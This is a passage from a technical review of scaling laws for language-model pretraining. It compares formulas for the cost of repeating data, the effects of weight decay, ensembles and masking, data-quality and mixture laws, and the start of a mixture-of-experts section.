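Under this formula, extra epochs can stop helping but never raise the predicted loss. D′ always lies between U and RU, so the predicted loss lies between that of one epoch over U tokens and that of one epoch over RU fresh tokens. The loss in real runs can end up above that range. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and excluded the affected runs they could identify from their fit.

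Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens in full and add a separate cost for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

With one epoch, the last term is zero, which leaves Hoffmann's law. Each further epoch lowers the data term by less than the one before but adds the same amount to the penalty, so the loss eventually starts to rise. This happens sooner for a large model trained on little text, because N/U is higher. Counting repeated tokens in full also makes sense if, as some researchers argue, the data term mostly reflects a limited number of training steps rather than a shortage of text.

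Lovelace and colleagues found this form by fitting Hoffmann's law to single-epoch runs, then comparing its predictions with the results of multi-epoch runs. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. With P = 0.023, the penalty explains 95 percent of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58 percent for effective data. A version with four constants, P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ, explains 99 percent. Its δ is 1.7, so each further epoch increases the penalty by more than the last.

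They also trained the models each law recommended, which is a better test than how well the law fits the data. With 500 million unique tokens, the runs ended at these perplexities.

| Law followed | 10¹⁹ operations | 2 × 10¹⁹ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann | 18.95 (390M parameters, 8 epochs) | 20.44 (700M, 10 epochs) |
| Muennighoff | 18.65 (550M, 6 epochs) | 19.34 (950M, 7 epochs) |
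| Lovelace, four constants | 18.48 (700M, 5 epochs) | 17.73 (2.2B, 3 epochs) |

Doubling the compute made the results worse under the first two laws, which an effective-data law cannot predict. The extra compute helped only under the penalty law, which called for a much larger model and fewer epochs. The simple version of the penalty shows why. Since C = 6NRU, (R − 1)N/U equals C/(6U²) − N/U, so for a given amount of compute and unique text, the penalty falls as the model grows.

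Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice in 2023, to increase epochs faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants of the underlying law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann's experiments. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation among Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, while refitted constants explained 99 percent. With the refitted constants, the discount on parameters practically disappeared and the formula favored larger models too. The reanalysis is convincing about the formula, but Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice directly, with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, far more than Lovelace used. In that test, a model 27 percent smaller than Hoffmann's law recommends reached a lower loss, so the best split between parameters and epochs at large scale is still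 uncertain.

The size of the penalty also varies between sets of training runs. Switching to a more strictly filtered set of web text changed P by only 5 percent. But fitting Muennighoff's runs, which had a different architecture, tokenizer and training settings, gave a P of 0.0029, about an eighth of the original value.

### Measuring what a repeated token is worth

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens directly instead of inferring it from a fitted law. Their main experiment is a grid of 175 runs on web text, covering five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, seven training lengths from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. Runs with the same model size and training length have the same settings and number of updates, and differ only in how much of their text is fresh.

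They compare every repeated run with two others.

- One epoch over the same U tokens. This comparison matters to a lab that has run out of text and must decide whether to keep training. Chai and Xiong look up how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss as the repeated run, call that number U_eq, and define the value of a repeated token as η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U). If η is 1, repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones, and if it is 0, they are worthless.
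- One epoch over D fresh tokens, with the same compute. The repeated run's excess loss over this baseline is the price of not having enough text.

In a separate example, a 59-million-parameter model trained for two epochs over 25 billion tokens reached 1.0308 bits per byte, while one epoch over 50 billion fresh tokens gave 1.0296. By the first comparison, the repeated run was worth 46.2 billion fresh tokens, so each token in the second epoch was worth 0.85 of a fresh one. But the loss curve is so flat at this point that a measurement error of 0.002 bits per byte could put that value anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

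On the grid, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one at every training length. Tokens in later epochs were worth less, particularly in short runs. By eight epochs, the average value of repeated tokens had fallen to zero or below in runs with 5 tokens per parameter, but was still about 0.65 in runs with 300.

The excess loss follows a simple rule:

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) × N_total/U

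N_total includes the embeddings, and z is the same quantity as in Lovelace's penalty. On a log scale, the rule explains 96 percent of the variation among the 113 repeated runs whose excess loss was large enough to measure reliably, and adding another term for model size barely improves the fit. If the embeddings are left out, z equals R(R − 1) divided by the tokens per parameter. For a fixed training length, the excess loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs. Four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter give a z of 0.6 and an excess loss of about 0.012 bits per byte.

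The grid also confirms the problem with effective data. For 80 of the repeated runs, Chai and Xiong had also trained a single-epoch model on the same unique tokens, and 21 of the 80 ended with a higher loss than that model, by as much as 3.21 bits per byte. No value of η between 0 and 1 can reproduce this result. Fitting an effective-data law to the whole grid raised the data exponent β to 1.04, compared with 0.19 for the single-epoch runs alone. The fitted law predicted even the single-epoch runs badly, with a typical error of 13 percent, compared with 3 percent for a law with a penalty in z. Including badly overfitted runs in an effective-data fit can therefore produce the wrong exponent even for fresh data.

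From the value of repeated tokens, Chai and Xiong derive a critical epoch count, the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This is about four to five epochs for runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for runs of 300 tokens per parameter. It hardly depends on model size within the grid. Longer runs can use more repetition because the harm from repeating falls quickly as unique text per parameter increases, while the benefit the lab would get from fresh data falls more slowly. The familiar limit of four epochs is therefore too strict for small models trained on a lot of text.

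Chai and Xiong also calculated the best use of compute when the amount of unique text is fixed. At first, model size and the number of epochs should each grow roughly with the square root of compute, but this stops helping near the critical epoch count. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss comes from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, and any larger run within the grid's range has a higher predicted loss. The calculation doesn't cover runs with fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, which include Lovelace's recommended 2.2-billion-parameter model, so the two results don't contradict each other.

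### Why studies disagreed about model size

Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether repeating data harms larger models more. In the rule for excess loss, model size affects the result only through z, so the answer depends on what a researcher keeps fixed while changing the size. Chai and Xiong tested three designs.

| Kept fixed | Effect of a larger model on z | Result |
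| --- | --- | --- |
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | Rises with model size | Lowest loss after 15.3 epochs at 127M parameters, 3.6 at 2B |
| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | Falls slightly | Lowest loss after 3.7 to 4.4 epochs from 23M to 1.2B |
| Training tokens per parameter (20), half of them from a subset seen eight times | Falls slightly | Excess loss one third lower at 1.2B than at 45M |

The slight fall in the last two rows comes from the embeddings, which make up a smaller share of larger models. All three results are for web text. On code, loss in the second design reached its lowest point earlier, after 3.1 epochs for the smallest model and 2.5 for the largest.

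When the amount of text is fixed, larger models overfit sooner. After 32 epochs on the same billion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.50 bits per byte higher than after one epoch, while the 14-million-parameter model's loss was still lower than after one. Xue and colleagues also kept the text fixed in a 2023 study and found that repetition hurts larger models more. Muennighoff's four-epoch result comes from runs with about 20 tokens per parameter, where z is only about 0.6 and the rule predicts little harm from repetition. A lab can therefore apply the best number of epochs for a small model to a larger one only if it increases the unique text in proportion.

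Qin and colleagues reported in 2026 that repeated tokens lose value as tokens per parameter increase, but they gain value on Chai and Xiong's grid, and this conflict is unresolved. Qin's team inferred the value from a fitted law, and Chai and Xiong show that small errors in such a law can cause large errors in the inferred value. But Qin's team also tuned the weight decay of each run, while Chai and Xiong used none, and this difference could matter a great deal.

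### Regularization and ensembles

Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly toward zero at every update, which makes it harder for the model to memorize individual passages. It is a form of regularization, a term for methods that limit overfitting. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the usual setting of 0.1 is much too low when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

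They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard weight decay, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss they could reach was 3.75. They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss kept falling as the models grew, toward a fitted limit of 3.43.

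Kim and colleagues did better still with an ensemble, training several models separately with different random starting points and data orders and averaging their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss falls to 3.17 as the number of models and their size grow without limit. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that, and 2.29 times as much to match the limit of the well-regularized single model. Both figures are extrapolations, and the ensemble figure extrapolates from one fitted limit to another. The gains are smaller but still large for the models that Kim and colleagues actually trained. The standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and 2.09 times as much to match one.

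Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the real text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. The single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

Kim and colleagues also measured how these gains change with the amount of text, which matters most for comparing labs. They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and for all three recipes the best achievable loss fell with an exponent of 0.23 or 0.24, toward similar floors. If this pattern holds, a better recipe lowers the coefficient of the data term but doesn't change its exponent, so it has the same effect as multiplying the amount of text by a fixed factor at any scale. The agreement is weak evidence, however, because each fit has three constants and only four data points.

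Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty P from 0.023 to 0.007, and raising it to 3.0 cut P to 0.0008. But in single-epoch training, stronger weight decay made the loss worse at every compute budget, and the fitted floor E rose from 1.84 to 2.05 and then to 2.79. Stronger weight decay helps only when a run repeats its data many times. With 500 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, weight decays of 0.1 and 1.0 gave about the same perplexity. With three times the compute, perplexity was 16.63 with a weight decay of 1.0 and 18.16 with 0.1.

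In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested masking, which trains a model to predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with random tokens hidden. With 100 million unique tokens, adding masking to strong weight decay lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. At 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, though it requires a second forward pass for every batch. They also found that larger models benefit more from additional unique text, which is consistent with a coupled law but not with the additive law.

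Strong weight decay also changes comparisons between types of model. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, do better than ordinary models when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with the usual weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for a diffusion model and 3.88 for an ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. Much of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with a badly tuned ordinary model.

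### Repeating only part of the data

Labs often repeat some sources more than others, and even a carefully cleaned dataset contains duplicates. The average number of epochs, D/U, can therefore be very misleading.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 90 percent of each model's training tokens from fresh documents and 10 percent from a pool that they repeated. They kept these shares fixed and varied the size of the pool, so a smaller pool meant more repeats. Medium-sized pools did the most damage. A large pool repeated a few times is nearly as good as fresh text, and a tiny pool repeated thousands of times also tends to do less harm.

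For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was repeating a pool of 4.5 million tokens about 155 times. Repeating a tenth of the data increased the loss by only a few percent at worst, but it wasted a third of the compute, because a model trained without repeats would have reached the same loss with 67 percent of it. For the smallest model, with 34 million parameters, the worst case wasted 19 percent. Chudnovsky and colleagues converted losses to compute with a curve fitted to only six runs, and they consider the exact percentages less certain than the peak itself. They found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it may not be specific to language models.

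The number of repeats that does the most harm falls almost in inverse proportion to model size N, as N^−0.96. When extrapolated to the reference run's 96 billion parameters, the formula gives less than one repeat, which is impossible. Larger models are probably still harmed most by fewer repeats of larger pools, but this formula can't be used to estimate how many repeats.

Chai and Xiong's experiments with up to 32 repeats are consistent with this. None of their mixtures of fresh and repeated text was measurably better than fresh text alone. When scaled down to the repeated share, their rule for repeating the whole dataset overestimated the harm about fourfold, so partial repetition needs its own formula. Drawing a third of the training tokens from a subset seen four times was slightly worse than drawing half of them from a larger subset seen twice, although both runs had the same number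 of unique tokens.

The order matters much more. Repeating each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The type of text matters too. In a 59-million-parameter model, the loss after 16 epochs on code was 0.16 bits per byte above the best result for code, whereas the loss on books had not risen. A single value of R for a whole training mixture does not capture these differences.

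### The reference run with 500 billion unique tokens

Suppose the lab behind the reference run has only 500 billion unique tokens. Besiroglu's constants give 96 billion parameters and 1.74 trillion training tokens, so R is 3.5 and z is 0.47. If all of those training tokens were unique, the predicted loss would be 1.960. Stopping after one epoch would save 71 percent of the compute and give a loss of 2.000. Further epochs can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.040 nats, and the formulas disagree about how much of that reduction would be lost to repetition.

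Under the effective-data formula, with R* at 15.4, the 1.74 trillion tokens are equivalent to 1.64 trillion fresh ones, which adds only 0.0014 nats to the loss. The discount on parameters adds another 0.0045 nats, because 96 billion parameters are 3.7 times the compute-optimal number for 500 billion tokens. Lovelace's simple penalty is 0.023 × 0.47, or 0.011 nats. Chai and Xiong's rule gives 0.009 bits per byte, which is about 0.027 nats per token at 4.2 bytes per token.

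Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter model is a useful check on the formulas because its 20 tokens per parameter and four epochs are close to the ratios of the reference run. Its measured excess loss of 0.5 percent is about 0.011 nats if its loss was near the 2.15 that Besiroglu's constants predict. The table compares this excess with the formulas' predictions. The last column gives the compute that a run with unlimited fresh data would need to match the repeated run's loss, as a share of the repeated run's compute.

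| Formula | Excess loss, 8.7B model | Excess loss, reference run | Fresh-data compute for the same loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muennighoff, both discounts | 0.017 | 0.006 | 80% |
| Lovelace, one constant | 0.014 | 0.011 | 66% |
| Lovelace, four constants | 0.038 | 0.088 | 7% |
| Chai and Xiong | 0.033 | 0.027 | 38% |
| Measured | about 0.011 | | |

The first two formulas come close to the measured value, while the other two overestimate it by about a factor of three. Chai and Xiong's formula probably does so partly because they used no weight decay, while Muennighoff and colleagues used 0.1. The four-constant penalty fitted Lovelace's own runs best, but it grows with roughly the square root of model size even when R and N/U stay the same. This growth hardly matters among small models but adds up to a huge factor at 96 billion parameters. The formula predicts a loss of 2.05 for the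 reference run, which is worse than stopping after one epoch. An excess of 0.006 to 0.011 nats is more plausible.

Even that is a long extrapolation in model size. The reference model is 266 times as large as the largest model on Chai and Xiong's grid, which covers 23 to 361 million parameters. It is about 85 times as large as the largest in Lovelace's fit and 11 times as large as Muennighoff's largest. The number of epochs, the tokens per parameter and z are well within the tested ranges, so the forecast depends on the assumption that only these ratios matter.

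Chai and Xiong's own results suggest that this assumption fails somewhere. Their formula for the critical epoch count gives 5.4 for the reference run, so at 3.5 epochs a repeated token should still be worth more than half a fresh one. But if the excess loss is 0.027 out of a possible gain of 0.040, a repeated token is worth only about a sixth of a fresh one. At a given number of epochs and tokens per parameter, the benefit of fresh data shrinks as models grow. The two rules agree on the grid, probably because the loss added by repetition shrinks at a similar rate there, as embeddings fall from 53 percent of the smallest model to 15 percent of the largest. In very large models, embeddings are already a negligible share, so the added loss stops shrinking while the benefit of fresh data keeps falling. At least one of the two rules must therefore fail before 96 billion parameters.

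The lab could also change the split between model size and epochs. Under Lovelace's simple penalty, the best choice is 135 billion parameters and 2.5 epochs, but this lowers the loss by less than 0.001 nats. A more cautious option is to avoid repeating data by training a model with 333 billion parameters for a single epoch. Its predicted loss is 1.974 with Besiroglu's constants, or 1.990 if Muennighoff's discount on parameters is added. That would be a little worse than the plausible forecasts for the repeated run (1.966 to 1.971) but much better than the worst forecast (2.05). However, the larger model would cost about three and a half times as much to run. It would also have only 1.5 tokens per parameter, and the refit is unreliable in that range because Besiroglu and colleagues left out the runs with the fewest tokens per parameter.

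## Correcting for data quality and mixture

Strict filtering leaves a lab with fewer unique tokens, so it has to repeat them more often. The lab filters anyway because some text is more useful than other text. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two quality classifiers to rank the documents in a large web crawl. An explanation of how Australia Day became a national holiday ranked in the top 5 percent, and a 2002 forum post by someone looking for a video game copier ranked in the bottom fifth. The laws in the previous sections value a token from either document equally.

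### Turning quality into a number

The simplest measure of quality is based on noise, the share of the text that is damaged. If 10 percent of a corpus is corrupted, its quality is 0.9. Noise is easy to control in an experiment, but it accounts for little of the difference between the two documents above, since the forum post is readable.

A corpus can be free of errors and still be redundant, with thousands of near-copies of the same page, or miss whole subjects. Researchers estimate redundancy from how far the text can be compressed or how tightly its documents cluster. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) suggests that redundancy and gaps in coverage can change the best balance between model size and data. It offers this as an explanation for its own fits, in which the model exponent α was larger than the data exponent β.

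Quality can also mean usefulness for a chosen target, so a document's quality depends on which target is chosen. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web documents by their similarity to training examples from ten standard benchmarks and keeps the highest-ranked tenth of the text. Models trained on this selection needed 2.1 times less compute to match the benchmark accuracy of models trained on a leading public dataset, and 4.7 times less to match that of models trained on unfiltered text.

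### A law with a quality term

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, use the noise definition and add a quality score Q to Hoffmann's law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Clean text has a Q of 1, which leaves the original law unchanged. To vary Q, the researchers took ordinary web text and replaced half the tokens in some documents with random ones. Damaging a quarter of the documents gave a Q of 0.75. They trained a small eight-layer model on about 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens at seven values of Q between 0.5 and 1, with three runs for each combination. They then did the same for English-to-German translation, blanking out tokens instead of replacing them with random ones.

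| Task | B | β | γ | E | γ/β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language modeling | 1,442 | 0.396 | 0.401 | 3.44 | 1.01 |
| Translation | 140 | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

The last column helps to interpret the others. The data term equals B/(D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so in this law quality multiplies the amount of data, which changes the coefficient but not the exponent β. For language modeling, the multiplier is almost exactly Q, so a corpus with half its documents damaged is equivalent to a clean corpus about half its size. The effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality when γ/β is below 1, which is the case only for translation. Subramanyam and colleagues draw this conclusion from γ being below 1, but in their own derivation γ already includes a factor of β.

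The published losses also suggest that lower data quality affects more than the coefficient. Lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 raised the loss by 0.298 nats at 100 million tokens, 0.129 at 1 billion and 0.087 at 10 billion. If only the coefficient changed, each tenfold increase in data should have shrunk this gap by a factor of about 2.5, but the last one shrank it by only 1.5. On a curve through the clean runs, the half-damaged corpus matches a clean corpus about half its size at the two smaller sizes, but only about a third its size at 10 billion tokens. Some of the harm therefore seems to persist as data grows, which would mean a higher floor or a lower exponent. One possible reason is that a model trained on random tokens learns to assign them some probability, and more data of the same kind does not correct this.

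The experiment has other limits. Subramanyam and colleagues used only one model size per task, so they could not fit A or α, and their E includes the loss from the model being small. Their γ also depends on the learning rate. It was about 0.39 at sensible settings, 0.18 when the rate was too high and 0.04 when it was much too low. Random token swaps are rare on the web, so nobody can look up the Q of a real corpus. The researchers advise practitioners to combine several indirect measures with chosen weights, which makes Q partly a matter of judgment.

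### Filtering against repetition

The first scaling law for the trade-off between filtering data and repeating it came from models that match images with captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) compared training on 128 million image–caption pairs with training on only the best 10 percent, as chosen by a popular filter. When models trained on 128 million samples, including repeats, the filtered data gave 7.5 percent higher accuracy, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered data was better. By then, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair more than 30 times.

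Goyal and colleagues account for both data quality and repetition in the exponent of their scaling law. Each pool of data has its own exponent, which shrinks toward zero as the model trains on the same samples repeatedly. They trained their models by comparing the samples in a batch with one another, so the result may not carry over to text.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied the same trade-off in language models, with more than 2,000 training runs. Each run mixed a limited amount of valuable target text with unlimited generic text. In one experiment, they used the best part of a web corpus as the target and varied how strictly they selected it. They trained models of about 100 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens and measured the loss on the data used to train the quality classifier. With only the top 1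 percent of documents as the target, the best loss at 30 billion tokens was 2.80. With only the next-best 9 percent, it was 2.33.

However, the example exaggerates the harm of strict filtering. The top 1 percent amounted to only 26 million tokens, and the smallest share of target text that Sedova and colleagues tried was 10 percent. Training on 30 billion tokens at that share meant about 115 passes over the same text. A 1 percent share would have meant about 12 passes and probably a much lower loss.

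In their other comparisons, the strictest selection always gave the lowest loss when they cut every quality band to the same number of tokens. When the bands kept their natural sizes, documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles were best up to about 5 billion training tokens, and the wider band from the 90th percentile was best after that. With five times as much text in every band, the wider band became best at about 14 billion tokens. With ten times as much, it did not become best within 30 billion. The right filter therefore depends on how long the lab intends to train and how much text it starts with.

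Sedova and colleagues also found that the best number of passes over scarce text rises with the length of training, reaching 15 to 20. They contrast this with the rule of thumb of four epochs, but that rule describes how many times text can be repeated and still be almost as good as fresh text. A repeated pass can be worth much less than fresh text and still be worth making if the scarce text is what the lab cares about.

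### Laws that join mixture, quality and repetition

In Sedova's law, let h be the share of training tokens that come from the target text, U_t the number of unique target tokens and R_t the number of passes over them. The effective amount of data is

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × U_t × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(R_t − 1)/r₁))]

The part in square brackets is Muennighoff's discount for repetition, now applied only to the target text. Quality enters through τ, the value of a target token relative to a generic one. For a model of fixed size, the loss on the target text is

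L = E + B/D_eff^β + c × h

where the last term is a fitted cost that grows with the target's share. The exponent β is the same for every mixture, so quality again acts on the amount of data and not on how fast the loss falls. A version for several model sizes multiplies the data term by a power of N, because larger models overfit the target text sooner.

Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the first half of each training run and predicted the second half. It explained 95 percent of the weighted variation in loss for German text mixed with English, but only 71 percent in the quality experiment. In that experiment, a version that ignored repetition explained 14 percent, and a version with Goyal's shrinking exponent did worse than predicting the average. The version with the shrinking exponent was slightly better at picking the best share of target text there, though both laws were typically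 off by a factor of two to three. Choosing a mixture is harder still for a model larger than any in the fit. For German, following the law's recommendation wasted 58 percent of the training tokens compared with the best mixture.

*InfoLaw* handles a whole range of quality at once. Liu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, sorted their documents into six buckets by quality score, numbered d = 0 (the top 5 percent) to 5. They define the information a model gains in training as

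I = Σ f_d × U_d × log D × (1 − e^(−λ × R_d / log D))

where U_d is the number of unique tokens used from a bucket and R_d is the number of passes over them. The density f_d is e^(−0.922d), so a fresh token from one bucket is worth about 2.5 times as much as one from the next bucket down. The rate λ grows with the logarithm of model size, which makes repeated text lose value faster in larger models. The loss then follows a single power law, L = 3.74 × I^(−0.044).

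Liu and colleagues fitted these constants to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. They then predicted the loss of runs with new mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum of 0.96 percent. These errors are small partly because the loss changes slowly with information. With an exponent of 0.044, doubling the information lowers the loss by only 3 percent, so an error of 0.96 percent is equivalent to misjudging the information by about 24 percent. Among 25 new mixtures for the same model, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, which is high enough to narrow the choice but not to identify the best one. The law also has no floor, and its "loss" comes from scores on five benchmarks instead of held-out text.

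This law gives all the mixtures the same exponent, and the results for five preset mixtures fall close to one line. When Liu and colleagues trained on many more tokens per parameter, the results fell on a second, nearly parallel line. The coefficient had changed, so 3.74 is not a universal constant even within one lab's experiments.

The law's recommended mixtures show the same trade-off as Sedova's runs. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 500 billion tokens of source text, a run of 300 billion tokens should take 55 percent of its tokens from the top bucket and almost nothing from below the top 20 percent. A run of a trillion tokens should take 40 percent from the top bucket, which still means about 16 passes over that bucket, and 21 percent from the third. Smaller models should keep to stricter selections for longer.

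Some mixture laws assume unlimited text of every kind, so they ignore repetition. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes an additive version in which the mixture changes only the floor E, not the coefficients or exponents. Under this law, the best mixture for a small model is also the best at any scale. Other laws let the mixture interact with model size and data, and *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) lists one with extra terms for sources that help or hinder each other.

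*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* is hard to reconcile with the view that data quality changes only the floor of the loss curve. The best filter kept the top 3 percent of the text at 10²⁰ operations and, by extrapolation, would keep the top 30 percent at 10²³, even though no run repeated any data. If the best filter changes with scale, the curves for strict and loose filters must cross. Curves that differ only in their floor, or only in the coefficient of one term, never cross, so either an exponent or at least two other constants must change. However, the study ranked filters by benchmark accuracy, so the curves may not cross in pretraining loss.

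### Better data and the best split of compute

*DeepSeek LLM* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, provides the most direct evidence that data can change an exponent. The lab estimated how best to divide compute between model size and training data on three datasets: an early version of its own data, a later, better version, and OpenWebText2, a smaller public set that it considered better still. The best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.450 on the first, C^0.524 on the second and C^0.578 on the third. With ten times the compute, a lab should therefore make its model 2.8 times as large on the early data and 3.8 times as large on OpenWebText2. DeepSeek concluded that a larger share of any extra compute should go to the model when the data is better.

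Under the additive law, the best model size grows as compute raised to the power β/(α + β). Taken at face value, DeepSeek's result means the ratio of β to α rose from 0.82 to 1.37 as the data improved, which a change in the coefficients alone could not produce.

A change in the coefficient also favors larger models, but by the same factor at every scale. Suppose better filtering makes each token in the reference run as useful as two. Since C = 6ND, this has the same effect as doubling the compute. With Besiroglu's constants, the best model grows from 96 to 137 billion parameters, the number of training tokens falls from 1.74 to 1.22 trillion, and the loss drops from 1.960 to 1.943. A lab that compared two datasets at a single budget could not tell whether the coefficient or the exponent had changed.

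DeepSeek compared several compute budgets but only three datasets, and exponents of this kind are sensitive to other experimental choices. Porian and colleagues moved theirs from 0.84 to 0.50 without changing the data. In contrast to DeepSeek's results, the experiments on matching data to target tasks found a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter regardless of how the text was selected. Even a change in the coefficient alone should have moved that ratio. If the 4.7-fold saving in compute came entirely from more valuable tokens, the best ratio under Besiroglu's constants would be about five times lower than for unfiltered text. It remains unclear whether better data reliably shifts the best split between parameters and tokens.

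### When a lower loss means easier text

Removing unpredictable text from a training corpus lowers the training loss, and a scaling law fitted to that loss will have better-looking constants. People often mistake these changes for evidence of a better model.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved states of models during training, and fitted

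L_y − E_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ

where x and y are two texts and each E is the floor for that text. If only the amount of data limits both losses, κ is the ratio of the two data exponents. A κ of 1 would mean that more data reduces the two losses at the same relative rate.

Changing the training data moved the fitted curve much more than changing the architecture or tokenizer. Over the range from 0 to 2 bits per byte, the area between the old and new curves was 0.22 when the data changed, 0.02 when the architecture changed and 0.01 when the tokenizer changed. The architectures were as different as Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text through a running internal state. Architecture can still affect how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, but two models that reach the same loss on the same training data tend to do about equally well on other text. Mayilvahanan and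 colleagues report these areas without separate values for K and κ, so we can't tell from their result whether the data changes the coefficient, the exponent or the floors.

Their results for three Llama models show how misleading a comparison across datasets can be. The models each have 417 million parameters, use the same tokenizer and were trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is web text filtered for educational value, C4 is more lightly filtered web text, and the Pile is a collection of text from varied sources. The last column is the average loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks.

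| Training data | Loss on its own kind of text | Loss on the Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on benchmark answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.68 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 | 2.90 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.05 | 3.29 | 4.78 |

The Pile model has the lowest loss of the three when each is tested on its own kind of text, but the FineWeb-Edu model does clearly better on the benchmarks. Testing both on the same text does not settle which is better, because each has the lower loss on the text it was trained on. The Pile model still has the lower average loss across five general text collections, at 3.41 compared with 3.58.

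The benchmark average is also biased toward models trained on educational text. More than two thirds of the FineWeb-Edu model's lead over the Pile model comes from MMLU, whose exam questions resemble such text. On two other benchmarks, which test everyday situations and physical common sense, the C4 model has the lowest loss of the three.

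## Correcting for mixture-of-experts models

The laws so far describe dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so a single variable, N, could represent both the model's size and the compute used per token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its scaling law needs at least one more variable. Researchers disagree about whether that variable changes only the law's coefficients or also its exponents.

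### Routing, sparsity and granularity

A standard language model alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own and hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a dense model's layer with several networks, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones.

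For example, a dense block with 4 million attention parameters and 8 million feed-forward parameters uses all 12 million for every token. With eight experts of 8 million parameters each and one expert per token, the block has 68 million parameters in total but still only 12 million active ones. Apart from the router's small amount of computation, it needs the same number of operations per token as the dense block.

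A designer can also cut the experts into smaller pieces. Halving each one gives 16 experts of 4 million parameters, and if every token goes to two of them, the total and active parameter counts stay the same. But the router can now choose among 120 pairs instead of 8 single experts. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, measure the degree of splitting by "granularity", the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. It is 1 for the eight large experts and 2 for the sixteen small ones. The definition in *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives half that value for the same experts.

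Sparsity has no standard definition either. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of experts that are inactive, which is 87.5 percent in the eight-expert block. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report on an open model with a trillion parameters, divides total experts by active ones, which gives 8. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) uses the share of all parameters that are inactive, which gives 82 percent.

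### Which N belongs in the formulas

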